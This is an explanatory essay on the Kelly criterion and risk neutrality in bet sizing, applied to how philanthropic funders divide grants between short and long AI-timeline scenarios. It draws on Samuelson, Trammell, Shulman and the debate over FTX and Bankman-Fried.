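# Kelly betting and the division of philanthropic money between short and long AI timelines

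## The funder's choice and the mathematics of bet sizing

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding how much of one's money to stake on a bet. In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, the Bell Labs scientist J. L. Kelly (1956) derived it from a problem about noisy communication lines, and gamblers and investors have used it ever since. Philanthropists who want the arrival of advanced AI to go well also cite it when they debate how to divide their money between work that is useful if AI transforms the world soon and work that is useful if the change comes late. Some of them cite it as a reason to bet heavily on one date, others as a reason to spread the money.

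An AI timeline is the time left until AI transforms the world. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) places that point roughly where AI could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the worldwide pace of technological progress. A timeline scenario is one range of dates for reaching that point, such as "before 2030".

Individual donors already face the problem. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) describes putting much of the money from a job at a tech startup into a donor-advised fund (an account that can pay out only to charity) and then wondering how much to give away each year. Dickens's working assumption is that "after the singularity, my money doesn't matter anymore". Dickens is deciding when to give, while the dispute over Kelly is mostly about what to give to. The assumption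 matters for both, because a funder who accepts it has no reason to hold money back past the singularity.

### Why the date matters to a grant

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American labs very probably gets there first, and governments have no binding international agreements in place. In the 2045 scenario, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the people who worry about AI risk have had twenty more years to think and save.

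Early and late dates call for different grants. If the date is early, Forethought favours detailed plans for reducing risk with techniques that are ready to use now. In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney adds policy and governance work inside AI companies. If the date is late, slower projects have time to mature. High-school and college students can become researchers, a candidate for junior political office can rise to a senior one, and China can develop its own AI safety community. A programme for high-school students does very little good if AI transforms the world while they are still in college.

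Ord does the arithmetic for one such project, a book. It takes about five years to plan, sell, write and publish a book and for readers to absorb it. Ord thinks there is about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had. Work tied to today's circumstances instead loses expected value from the chance that transformative AI arrives late. For example, a plan built around the companies that now lead the field becomes much less useful if others have overtaken them by 2035.

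Some grants can be useful on both short and long timelines. Delaney thinks US government policy work matters on nearly all timelines, and Forethought points out that work aimed at short timelines also builds a research community that can turn to other problems if timelines prove longer. A model that assigns every grant to one scenario leaves out this overlap and makes the choice look starker than it is.

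A funder needs to know more about a scenario than its probability. Forethought uses "leverage" to mean the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario comes about. For a funder, this is how much good an extra dollar does in that scenario, and it has nothing to do with borrowing. A funder also has to consider the stakes, meaning how much good depends on success in that scenario. A scenario can have high leverage and low stakes, or the reverse.

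### A single bet

Kelly imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of games before they become common knowledge. The wire is noisy, so some of its tips are wrong. Suppose 60% of them are right and the gambler can bet at even money, so a winning $1 bet returns $2.

The gambler maximises expected money by staking everything every time. Each round then multiplies the expected bankroll by 1.2, so after ten rounds it is about six times the starting sum. But the gambler has any money left only if all ten tips were right, which has a probability of 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Anyone who keeps betting this way indefinitely is certain to go broke.

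Kelly had the gambler stake a fixed fraction f of the bankroll each time instead. A win multiplies the bankroll by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over a long run about 60% of the bets win, so the average growth per bet, measured in logarithms, settles at

0.6 × log(1 + f) + 0.4 × log(1 − f).

This is largest where 0.6/(1 + f) equals 0.4/(1 − f), which gives f = 0.2. In general the even-money stake is the probability of winning minus the probability of losing. A few other stakes show how the two goals come apart:

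| Share of bankroll staked each round | Growth in expected money per round | Long-run growth per round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2% | 1.5% |
| 20% (Kelly) | 4% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 8% | −0.2% |
| 100% | 20% | ruin |

A gambler who bets twice the Kelly stake has a higher expected return than one who bets the Kelly stake, but almost certainly ends up poorer than at the start. The expected return is higher because a few extremely lucky runs raise the average.

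*Fortune's Formula or the Road to Ruin?* (Whelan, 2023) gives the usual form of the rule for odds other than even money, "edge over odds". If a dollar staked wins O dollars with probability p, the edge is p × O − (1 − p), and the fraction of the bankroll to stake is the edge divided by O, which is zero when the edge is zero. A 40% chance at odds of 2 to 1 has an edge of 0.2 per dollar, so the stake is 0.2/2, or 10% of the bankroll.

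Kelly explained that he used the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them, and not because of how the gambler values money. He also noted that the rule fails for a gambler who may bet one dollar a week but may not reinvest the winnings. That gambler should put the whole dollar on whatever has the highest expected value. One of the main disagreements among funders is whether a grant is more like the weekly dollar or the growing bankroll.

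### A race with several runners

A race is closer to the funder's situation, since there are several possible winners and exactly one of them wins. Suppose the gambler stakes the whole bankroll, putting a share a on each horse, and that a winning horse returns α dollars for every dollar staked on it. If that horse wins, the bankroll is multiplied by a × α. Taking the logarithm and averaging over the horses, each weighted by its probability p, gives

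sum of p × log(a × α) = sum of p × log(a) + sum of p × log(α).

The odds appear only in the last sum, which the gambler cannot change. He therefore needs only to choose the shares that maximise the sum of p × log(a), which he does by making each horse's share equal to its probability of winning. Under this proportional rule, Kelly wrote, "the gambler ignores the posted odds in placing his bets!" A horse with a 50% chance gets half the money whether it pays 2 to 1 or 20 to 1.

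Better odds don't change how much the gambler should bet, because they have two effects that cancel out. If the odds double, each extra dollar bet on the horse returns twice as much if it wins. But the gambler is also twice as rich if it wins, so on a logarithmic scale each dollar returned is worth half as much.

The rule also agrees with the formula for a single bet. Suppose a gambler again has the 60% tip and follows the rule, staking 60% of the bankroll on the tipped team and 40% on its opponent, both at even money. The gambler ends with 120% of the original bankroll if the tip is right and 80% if it is wrong. Staking 20% on the tipped team, as the formula recommends, and keeping the rest gives the same results.

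Kelly's result assumes that the track takes no cut. The gambler can then in effect hold money back by placing bets that cancel out, so staking everything is no disadvantage. If the track takes a cut, the best plan usually keeps some cash aside, and the stakes depend on the odds. If b is the share kept back, the stake on each horse worth backing is p − b/α. But if the gambler has no use for cash and must stake everything, the proportional rule holds whatever the odds and the cut, because the odds still form a separate sum that the stakes don't affect. A funder who shares Dickens's assumption about money after the singularity is in roughly that position.

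### Curvature and fractional Kelly

A second argument leads to the same bets without relying on a long run. It starts from how much the bettor values different amounts of money, which economists describe with a utility function. The function's coefficient of relative risk aversion, or curvature for short, measures how quickly the value of extra money falls. For a utility function u of an amount x, the curvature is −x × u″(x)/u′(x). In *Against much financial risk tolerance*, an essay on how philanthropists should invest, Trammell gives the curvature as 0 for a linear function, 1 for a logarithmic one, and higher for functions that bend more steeply.

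When the amount of money doubles, the next dollar is worth as much as before at curvature 0, half as much at curvature 1, and a quarter as much at curvature 2. A person with curvature 0 is risk-neutral about money. Logarithmic utility has curvature 1, which makes every doubling equally valuable, so going from $1m to $2m is worth as much as going from $50m to $100m. Logarithmic utility also falls without limit as the amount approaches zero, which is why the proportional rule always puts some money on every outcome that could happen.

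Someone who maximises expected logarithmic utility will place the Kelly bet even if they only ever bet once. The higher the curvature of a person's utility function, the less they bet. On the 60% even-money bet, Whelan's general formula gives a stake of about 38% of the bankroll at curvature 0.5, 20% at curvature 1 (logarithmic utility) and 10% at curvature 2. The curvature for philanthropic spending is an empirical question, and estimates of it differ.

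Many gamblers deliberately stake only a set fraction of the Kelly amount, a strategy called fractional Kelly. Metel (2017), in *Kelly betting on horse races with uncertainty in probability estimates*, reports that half is a popular choice. The usual reason for betting less is that gamblers can only estimate the probabilities, and treating an estimate as the truth leads to stakes that are too big. In the table above, half Kelly (a 10% stake instead of 20%) keeps about three quarters of the growth rate.

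Whelan shows that fractional Kelly only roughly matches the stakes that a bettor with higher curvature would choose. Dividing the Kelly stake by the curvature, so that a bettor with curvature 2 bets half Kelly, works well for the 60% bet at even money. It is less accurate for a 20% chance at odds of 9 to 1, where the Kelly stake is 11.1%. At curvature 2 the best stake is 4.8%, while half Kelly is 5.6%. At curvature 0.5 the best stake is 28.9%, while double Kelly is 22.2%. The two also differ in purpose, because curvature describes the bettor's preferences, whereas bettors use fractional Kelly mostly to allow for what they don't know.

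### Risk in money and risk in good done

Everything so far concerns risk in money. A donor might also be averse to risk in the amount of good the money does, and the two are easy to confuse. Tomasik (2013) traces ordinary caution about money to diminishing marginal utility, because covering basic needs matters more than a long shot at a second mansion. Similarly, a donor can be cautious about money because each extra dollar does less good, while being entirely risk-neutral about the amount of good it does.

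Suppose the good a fund does grows with the logarithm of its budget. A coin flip between a budget of $10m and one of $90m has an average of $50m, but it does only as much expected good as a certain $30m. A donor who maximises expected good, and so has no aversion to moral gambles, should therefore prefer a certain $40m to the flip. Trammell's essay assumes throughout that a philanthropist should maximise expected good, which is compatible even with accepting a 51% chance of doubling the world against a 49% chance of destroying it. It still argues for considerable financial caution.

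In practice, donors often take opposite attitudes to risk when investing and when giving. *Most donors get risk wrong*, by a donation adviser, describes donors who invest the money they plan to give at close to maximum risk, often in one company's stock, but then give it only to the organisations with the strongest evidence behind them.

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) defends aversion to risk in the good itself. Risk-avoidant donors give the better outcomes of a gamble less weight than their probabilities. In one illustration, the weights are the squares of the probabilities, so a 0.8 chance of an improvement gets a weight of 0.64 and a 0.4 chance gets 0.16.

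Buchak then considers a donor with $200 and two charities. Each $100 does one or two units of good, depending on the charity, and returns do not diminish. Suppose that exactly one charity does two units per $100, and each is equally likely to be that one. Giving everything to one charity does either two or four units of good, while splitting the money equally does three for certain. A donor who maximises expected good is indifferent, since both options average three. The risk-avoidant donor, who squares the probability of the better outcome, values giving everything to one charity at 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5, which is less than three, and so splits the money.

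Buchak's donor gains most from splitting money between two charities when each succeeds only if the other fails, and grants tied to rival timeline scenarios are close to that case. So aversion to moral risk can justify spreading money across timelines even if the last dollar does as much good as the first. But this donor cares about the risk in the overall outcome, so the case for splitting their own money depends on what others have done with theirs. If everybody else is already giving to one charity, the donor should give to the other.

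### The grant problem as a race

Metel writes the gambler's problem as maximising the sum, over all the horses, of each horse's probability times the logarithm of the wealth the gambler would have if it won. A funder's problem has the same shape. In place of horses there are timeline scenarios, exactly one of which will come about. In place of stakes there are grants aimed at each scenario, and only the grants aimed at the scenario that occurs do their intended work. The funder chooses how to divide the budget so as to maximise the sum of

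probability of the scenario × value of what was spent on that scenario.

At the best division, moving a dollar from one scenario to another gains nothing, so a scenario's probability p times the value of its next dollar is the same in every scenario. If value is logarithmic in the fund's own spending, the next dollar is worth 1/x when the fund has spent x. The ratio p/x must then be equal across scenarios, which is the proportional rule again.

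With logarithmic value, stakes affect the split but leverage doesn't. If a dollar buys twice as much in one scenario, the value there is log(2x), which equals log(2) + log(x), and the constant log(2) drops out as the odds did in the race. If twice as much good depends on the outcome there, the value is 2 × log(x), which changes the split as much as doubling the probability would. So a funder who accepts logarithmic value can use probabilities alone only if the stakes are equal.

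An example with invented figures helps compare the different views. A fund has $100m to spend. It divides all possible dates for AI's arrival into short, medium and long timelines, and each of its grants helps in only one of these scenarios. The stakes are equal in all three, and the fund is risk-neutral about the good it does. By the time work for each scenario is needed, other funders will also have spent money on it, and they will have spent more for longer timelines. The fund takes its probabilities from one forecaster, but a second, whom it has no strong reason to trust less, expects AI to take longer.

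| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Second forecaster's probability | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Other funders' spending | $50m | $200m | $500m |
| The fund's grants under the proportional rule | $30m | $50m | $20m |

The proportional answer uses only the top row and the size of the fund. It treats the fund's grants as the only money that counts in each scenario, just as a gambler's return on a horse comes only from the gambler's own stake. Trammell argues that the value of philanthropic spending depends on everyone's total spending in an area. By that measure, $30m adds 60% to what others will have spent on the short scenario, while $20m adds 4% to what they will have spent on the long one.

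## The case for large bets by nearly risk-neutral altruists

The proportional rule treats a donor's money as if nobody else were giving. Many effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, instead assume that one donor supplies a tiny part of what a cause receives. They conclude that the donor's last dollar does about as much good as the first, so the donor should give where the expected value is highest.

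Carl Shulman made the argument about careers in 2012 in *Salary or startup?*, written for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on doing good through their work. His example is Sam, a software engineer considering leaving Google to start a company. Sam would get little from a tenth pair of shoes, but a tenth donation can still vaccinate another child. Sam can therefore often treat a $1,000 donation as worth the same as a 1 in 10 chance of donating $10,000.

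Shulman used data from Hall and Woodward on American startups that had raised venture capital. The average founding team ended up with shares worth $9.2m, but two thirds of teams got less than $1m, and the top 2% got about half of all the money. Hall and Woodward also calculated that this gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed $9.2m to someone with curvature 0, $2.0m at curvature 1 and $0.9m at curvature 2. So a risk-neutral donor should value the same startup about ten times as highly as a person with curvature 2 who wants to spend the money on themselves.

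The argument has two premises. The first, which *Risk neutrality in EA* (2022) quotes from another 80,000 Hours article, is that "helping ten people is roughly ten times as good as helping one person". The second is that ten times as much money helps ten times as many people. Shulman accepted the second only while Sam's donations stay small relative to the cause, because a very large donor uses up the best opportunities.

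Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and promised to give away nearly all of his fortune, thought that point was very far off. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* reproduces part of Bankman-Fried's April 2022 interview with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. Bankman-Fried estimated that a donor could spend at least $100bn before running out of good uses for money. Wiblin agreed that returns to doing good don't really decline at the scale of one person's fortune. He said that gambling $10bn on an even chance of $20bn or nothing would be "madness" for an individual but "not so crazy" for an altruist.

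Bankman-Fried gave students the same advice in a talk at Stanford, which Naik transcribes in *SBF, extreme risk-taking, expected value, and effective altruism*. He told them that people who want to maximise their expected donations should often choose a path whose median donation is zero or close to it.

### Bankman-Fried's thread

In 2020 Bankman-Fried explained on Twitter how this view changes the size of a bet. He imagined someone with $100,000 who is offered an even-money bet on a coin that lands heads 75% of the time. The Kelly stake is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 of the bankroll, or $50,000.

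Bankman-Fried's second bet wins only 10% of the time but pays 10,000 times the stake. The edge per dollar is 0.1 × 10,000 − 0.9 = 999.1. Dividing this by the odds of 10,000 gives a Kelly stake of 9.99% of the bankroll, just under $10,000. Bankman-Fried called $10,000 reasonable in many cases but said he would bet more like $50,000. The larger bet raises the expected gain from about $10m to about $50m, but it carries a 90% chance of losing half the bankroll instead of a tenth.

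He would take the larger risk because he planned to donate the money. Malaria kills 400,000 people a year, he wrote, and saving one of them costs about $5,000, so malaria alone could absorb $2bn a year. Adding other diseases, global warming, nuclear weapons and so on brought him into the trillions. He therefore put a trillion dollars inside the logarithm and proposed maximising the expected value of

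log(W + $1,000,000,000,000),

where W is the donor's own wealth. As long as W is tiny compared with a trillion, this curve is almost a straight line, and maximising it is almost the same as maximising expected money.

Taken literally, the formula gives a bigger bet than Bankman-Fried recommended. It yields the Kelly stake for a trillion-dollar bankroll, about $100bn, so a person with $100,000 should stake all of it. He kept half back because a donor who loses everything can never bet again. That reason is sensible but isn't part of the formula, and he offered no calculation that leads to half.

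As *on kelly and altruism* points out, the case for betting big depends on the donor being small relative to all the money that donors have, not relative to the cost of solving the problem, so the trillion is also the wrong number to use. A problem might take trillions of dollars to solve and receive only $50m.

If the value of donors' money is logarithmic in the size of the whole pool, a donor should stake the Kelly fraction of the pool, or everything they have if that is less. For example, the Kelly fraction is 2% for a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the stake and a 49% chance of losing it, so a donor who holds 1% of the pool should bet everything, while one who holds 20% should bet a tenth of their money. This assumes that the other donors' fortunes don't rise and fall with the bet. *on kelly and altruism* concludes that an altruist can bet high at first but should "slow down when you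 become a big part of the donor pool".

### All the money on one scenario

Shulman, Wiblin and Bankman-Fried were discussing how to make money for charity, but if leverage is constant, their reasoning also determines how to divide grants. Tomasik concludes, for charities in general, that a risk-neutral donor should give everything to the one with the highest expected value, since moving any dollar elsewhere does less good.

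The expected good from a dollar aimed at one timeline scenario equals the scenario's probability times its leverage. With equal stakes, all the money should go to the scenario where that product is highest. For the fund with $100m, the probabilities are 0.3 for short timelines, 0.5 for medium and 0.2 for long, so at equal leverage it should spend the whole $100m on medium timelines.

Now suppose a dollar does more good if timelines are short. A bet on short timelines does more expected good than one on medium timelines once its leverage is more than 0.5/0.3, or about 1.67, times that of medium. In the table, one unit is the good that $1m does in the medium scenario, and long timelines have the same leverage as medium.

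| Short leverage relative to medium | Expected good, all on short | Expected good, all on medium | Expected good, proportional rule | Risk-neutral choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 30 | 50 | 38 | All on medium |
| 1.6 | 48 | 50 | 43 | All on medium |
| 1.7 | 51 | 50 | 44 | All on short |
| 3.0 | 90 | 50 | 56 | All on short |

A change in estimated leverage from 1.6 to 1.7 moves the entire $100m. The rule is just as sensitive to probabilities. With the second forecaster's figures and equal leverage, all the money goes to long timelines instead of short ones.

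Despite these jumps, a wrong choice near the threshold loses little expected good. If short leverage is really 1.6 and the fund puts everything on short, it gets 48 units instead of 50. At the threshold of 1.67, every division between short and medium does the same expected good. The loss is much larger when the estimate is far off. A fund that stays with medium when short leverage is really 3 gets 50 units instead of 90.

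The fund bases its choice on average leverage, so uncertainty around that average doesn't change the allocation. If short leverage is equally likely to be 1 or 3 times that of medium, the average is 2, and the fund puts everything on short, just as it would if it knew the figure was 2. The fund also doesn't count the chance of achieving nothing against a plan. With everything on short, there is a 70% chance that none of the grants do their intended work, so the median result is zero, as in Bankman-Fried's advice to the students.

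The all-or-nothing answer comes from assuming that leverage is constant. If the hundredth million spent on a scenario does as much good as the first, the best scenario for the first million is also the best for the rest. A funder who is risk-neutral about the good done can still divide the money if each scenario's best grants run out.

Constant leverage is a good approximation for a donor with $10,000, so giving it all to the best option makes sense. The assumption is much less plausible for the $100m fund. Other funders will have spent $50m on the short scenario, so putting the whole fund there would triple total spending on it.

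### When the good grants run out

The podcast's introduction to the Bankman-Fried interview described a choice between a certain $1bn for charity and a 10% chance of $15bn, and recommended the gamble because its expected value is $1.5bn. In *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*, the journalist Matthew Yglesias objects, though he accepts the reasoning for a choice between $1m and a 10% chance of $15m. If a hundred donors to global health all take that smaller gamble, they raise $150m on average instead of $100m. He argues that returns clearly diminish when a donor has billions of dollars to spend on grant-making and political influence.

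If the hundred gambles are independent, the donors also have about an 88% chance of raising more than the safe $100m. Donors who bet on timelines can't spread their risk this way, because only one scenario will come about and everyone who has backed medium timelines will succeed or fail together.

Wiblin later agreed with most of the criticism. He said he would lean towards a certain $1bn over a 10% chance of $15bn, because $15bn would be most of the funding in the neglected areas that Bankman-Fried cared about, and the last grants would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. He would still take a 10% chance of $15m over a certain $1m, since $15m spread over several years would add less than 1% to the funding of the fields he would support.

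A little curvature is enough to reverse the billion-dollar choice. If the good done grows as a fixed power of the donor's spending, the two options are equal at a curvature of about 0.15, because 15^0.85 is about 10. Tomasik guesses that $1bn would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1m, which implies a curvature of at least 0.10 to 0.17. Those values are much closer to risk-neutral than to logarithmic, but they make the gamble doubtful.

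Doubling a donation of a few thousand dollars may buy twice as many mosquito nets, but Constantin explains that returns fall for a donor with hundreds of millions, who has to fund many different projects, some better than others. Returns also fall within an organisation, where the first employee matters more than the hundredth. Constantin quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suggests that a donor's first dollar goes to a lobbying group run by exceptional people, the hundred-millionth to a mediocre group, and the ten-billionth to an incompetent one.

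Constantin notes that Bankman-Fried's foundation, the FTX Future Fund, gave grants to many small, new organisations. If it had found one project that could absorb unlimited money without getting worse, it should have given that project everything. The spread of grants suggests that the foundation didn't think it had found one.

*Extreme risk neutrality isn’t always wrong*, an essay written after FTX failed, still defends large bets, but only for some donors and causes. Its author thinks returns fall slowly as the health charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell receive more money, but still wouldn't bet GiveWell's whole annual budget on a 51% chance of doubling it. At 60%, the author would. The essay says everyone except the very largest donors and organisations should take the 51% bet with all the money they plan to donate, provided the odds still hold after tax and losing wouldn't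 seriously harm others.

The essay is much more cautious about AI safety, where it says the second $100m of research "buys much less than the first $100M". It gives no data for this, but the concession is significant for a defender of risk neutrality because a timeline fund mostly pays for AI safety work. On that view, a funder can reasonably put a total budget of $1m into a single scenario, but probably shouldn't do so with $100m.

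### Betting everything again and again

Constantin has another objection that would apply even if returns never diminished. A donor who stakes everything on one favourable bet after another will almost surely go broke, like the gambler with the private wire. As the number of rounds grows, the expected value depends on an ever less likely string of wins. Constantin argues that a sensible person should ignore outcomes this improbable, and that anyone who does should bet no more than the Kelly amount.

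*on kelly and altruism* gives the natural reply that Kelly bettors almost certainly end up richer, but a person who wants to maximise expected value isn't trying to end up richer in most cases. Such a person accepts a high chance of ruin for a small chance of an enormous gain, so showing that ruin is likely doesn't reveal a mistake in the calculation.

*Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* tries to make near risk neutrality intuitive with an example. A parasite is about to kill all 1,024 residents of a village. The donor has one gold coin, and a pharmacist will cure one randomly chosen resident per coin. The pharmacist also offers a bet with a 51% chance of doubling the stake, as many times as the donor likes. Spending the coin now gives each resident a 1 in 1,024 chance of survival. Betting everything ten times in a row raises that to 1 in 840, the chance of winning every bet and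 curing everyone, so the paper recommends betting.

The example doesn't quite support all-in betting, as a reader pointed out in a comment on the essay. If the donor can play without limit, betting one coin at a time gives about a 4% chance of reaching 1,024 coins before going broke, and so gives each resident about a 4% chance of survival, though a successful run takes tens of thousands of flips. Betting everything is best only if the pharmacist will stop after ten rounds. Money also stops helping the village after 1,024 coins, which favors patient betting when there is time for it.

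The force of the objection therefore depends on how many times a donor can stake the same money. A fund that divides $100m among timeline scenarios once, and gets no money back whichever scenario occurs, does not face almost certain ruin. It is closer to Kelly's example of a gambler who can bet one dollar a week but cannot reinvest his winnings, and who should therefore maximize expected value.

Bankman-Fried applied risk neutrality to more than money. The economist Tyler Cowen asked him whether he would repeatedly play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would, provided the new Earths did not interact with the old one. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* rejects that game but defends all-in bets with donations. The two positions are compatible because a donor can be risk-neutral about a sum that is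 small relative to the world's problems without being risk-neutral about the fate of the world.

### The collapse of FTX

FTX went bankrupt in November 2022. According to Naik, the likely trigger was a large loan of customers' money from FTX to Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud on all seven counts in November 2023, and he was sentenced to 25 years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction and the sentence in June 2026, as the Washington Examiner's *Appeals court upholds fraud conviction of Sam Bankman-Fried* (2026) reports.

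Some of Sam Bankman-Fried's critics think his attitude to risk helped cause the FTX disaster. *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong* puts the chance that it was a necessary cause at about 80%. Naik thinks that his philosophy of risk was key to what happened, and that effective altruist ideas were part of his motivation. Both are informed guesses based largely on his public statements. Some of his boldest decisions can also be explained without any special philosophy. He started FTX believing it had a 20% chance of success, and Constantin observes that almost anyone should take a 20% chance of building a hugely profitable company.

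FTX's collapse also isn't a clear case of a gambler losing everything. In *The Tragedy of SBF*, Aaronson presents the argument that FTX was profitable to the end, and reports that the chief executive who managed the bankruptcy recovered more than 90% of the missing customer funds.

Taking customers' deposits is a different kind of wrong from betting too much. Whether a donor follows Kelly or is risk-neutral doesn't determine whether they are honest. In *Sam Bankman-Fried and the geometry of conscience*, Aaronson argues that making billions to give to charity is still very good, but raiding deposits to do it is not. An honest calculation of expected value would also have included the harm to customers, employees and other charities, which put the worst outcome far below zero.

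To separate the size of the bet from the fraud, Yglesias imagines that a "Probability Fairy" had offered Bankman-Fried a 50.00001% chance of doubling his fortune, and that he had accepted and lost everything. Nobody would have stolen anything, but every project he funded would have had to shut down suddenly. Yglesias thinks the harm from that loss would far outweigh the benefit of doubling the money. People also avoid joining projects that may shut down without warning.

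A large timeline funder could do similar damage without gambling. If the fund in the example put its $100m into short timelines, it would supply two thirds of the money there. If it had promised that money over several years and then lowered its estimate of short leverage from 1.7 to 1.6, under the risk-neutral rule it would move everything it hadn't yet spent to medium timelines. The organisations it had been supporting would lose most of their funding because of a difference that the fund valued at about 4%.

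## The case for Kelly: long-run growth and share of influence

Donors who find all-in betting reckless have two reasons to follow Kelly instead, and a timeline fund could accept one without the other. The first is that a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up with the most money over a long series of bets. The second comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argued in 2013 that an altruist's influence over the future depends on their share of the world's wealth, and that someone who wants a large share should behave roughly as if utility were logarithmic.

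### Why the Kelly bettor ends up ahead

Suppose two people start with equal bankrolls and bet on the same tosses of the 60% coin. One stakes the Kelly amount, 20%, and the other stakes 40%. A win multiplies the Kelly bettor's bankroll by 1.2 and the bolder bettor's by 1.4, so the bolder bettor gains about 17% relative to the Kelly bettor. A loss multiplies their bankrolls by 0.8 and 0.6, so the bolder bettor loses 25% relative to the Kelly bettor. The bolder bettor is ahead only if they have won more than about 65% of the tosses so far. A timid bettor who stakes 10% is ahead of the Kelly bettor only if they have won fewer than about 57.5%.

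In the long run the share of wins settles at 60%, which lies between those two figures, so the Kelly bettor eventually passes both rivals for good. At growth rates of 2.0% and −0.2% a round, 100 rounds with exactly 60 wins turn the Kelly bettor's $1 into $7.49 and the bolder bettor's into 78 cents. The break-even stake is about 39% of the bankroll, and anyone who regularly bets more than that will almost surely lose nearly all their money over time.

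The general proof uses the same idea. The logarithm of final wealth is a sum with one term per round, and the Kelly stake maximizes the expected value of each term. Over n rounds, the Kelly bettor's expected lead in log wealth grows in proportion to n, while the random fluctuations around it grow only with the square root of n, so the lead eventually becomes much larger than the fluctuations.

Breiman, in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games*, proved that if a rival's strategy is "essentially different" from Kelly's, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's almost surely grows without limit. Thorp (2006), in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*, calls a strategy essentially different if the expected gap in log wealth grows faster than the gap's standard deviation. Every fixed stake other than Kelly's meets this definition, and strategies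 that vary the stake can too. Algoet and Cover later extended the result beyond independent, identical bets.

Breiman also covers races with several runners, where the proportional rule makes a bettor's money grow fastest. So a funder who could bet on the same race repeatedly and restake the returns would have a strong reason to use the rule.

### How long the long run is

The theorem doesn't give a date by which the Kelly bettor will be ahead. For the 60% coin, the chances that each rival leads are roughly as follows.

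| Rounds played | Chance the 40% bettor is ahead of Kelly | Chance the 10% bettor is ahead of Kelly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 10 | 38% | 37% |
| 100 | 13% | 30% |
| 1,000 | less than 0.1% | 6% |

This coin is unusually favourable. Thorp considers one that wins 51% of the time, for which the Kelly stake is 2%. After 10,000 tosses, the Kelly bettor's expected lead over someone who stakes 1% or 3% is only half a standard deviation, which gives about a 69% chance of being ahead. It takes a million tosses to make the lead nearly certain. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* similarly finds that the long run can be quite long for risky business ventures and undiversified speculative investments, but is moderate when risk is low.

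The Kelly bettor's bankroll also fluctuates widely. If the bets are small and frequent, the probability that the bankroll ever falls to a fraction x of its starting value is approximately x, so the bettor has about a 50% chance of being down by half at some point. Thorp found that most cautious gamblers are uncomfortable with this and bet less.

The finance professor William Ziemba simulated 1,000 bettors, each making 700 bets in a row with an edge of 14%. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) reports that the median Kelly bettor turned $1,000 into $17,269, and that 166 finished with more than $100,000. But 130 failed to make a profit, and the unluckiest had $18 left. When the bettors reduced their risk by staking half the Kelly amount, the median fell to $8,043, but only 46 failed to make a profit.

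Sports betting can come close to the conditions the theorem assumes. In a 1994 trial, Thorp and a partner typically placed five to fifteen bets a day on 101 days, sized them by Kelly, and made $123,000 from a $50,000 bankroll. Each bet was small, was settled quickly, and left money for the next one.

### Richer almost surely, but not better off on average

The economist Paul Samuelson accepted the growth theorem but spent decades objecting to what people inferred from it. In his 1971 paper *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences*, he agrees that a Kelly bettor is "virtually certain" to finish richer after enough rounds. It doesn't follow that Kelly betting gives the highest expected utility, or even comes close to it, however many rounds are played.

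With the 60% coin, the Kelly bettor's expected wealth after 100 rounds is about $50 for every dollar at the start, while that of someone who bets 40% of their wealth each round is about $2,200. The bolder bettor has only a 13% chance of being ahead of the Kelly bettor, but the winnings in those cases can be enormous. With more rounds, the size of these winnings grows faster than their probability falls. A risk-neutral bettor therefore has more reason to reject Kelly over 1,000 rounds than over ten.

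Samuelson's counterexample applies to every utility function that is a power of wealth, so the donor need not be risk-neutral. Suppose the good a donor does grows with the square root of final wealth, which is a curvature of 0.5. The best stake on the 60% coin is then about 38%, the same as for a single bet. Because the rounds are independent, the expected square root of final wealth is a product with one factor per round, and the stake that maximizes each factor also maximizes the product. That factor is 1.0198 with a 38% stake and 1.0150 with the Kelly stake. After 100 rounds, the 38% bettor does 1.6 times as much expected good as the Kelly bettor, and after 1,000 rounds more than 100 times as much. Yet the 38% bettor almost surely ends up much poorer than the Kelly bettor.

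The Kelly stake is too large for donors with curvature above 1. At curvature 2, utility is minus the reciprocal of wealth. A win at the Kelly stake multiplies the reciprocal by 1/1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 1/0.8. Weighted by their probabilities, these factors add up to 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the expected reciprocal doesn't change. Such a donor gains nothing by making the Kelly bet, however many times they repeat it, and would do better staking half as much.

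Samuelson made the point again in 1979 in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*. He conceded at the start that the Kelly bettor "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me", but he still preferred to bet according to his own taste for risk.

Trammell uses Samuelson's objection against effective altruists who cite Kelly, and calls the growth argument "simply a red herring". A donor who bets as if their utility were logarithmic will probably end up with more money, but the utility lost in the rare cases where they end up with less can exceed the utility gained in all the others. Trammell thinks the curvature of utility in philanthropy may well be above 1, which would call for more caution than Kelly betting, so the objection is not a defence of all-in betting. Trammell argues that donors should work out the curvature for their own cause, and that the growth theorem has no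 bearing on it.

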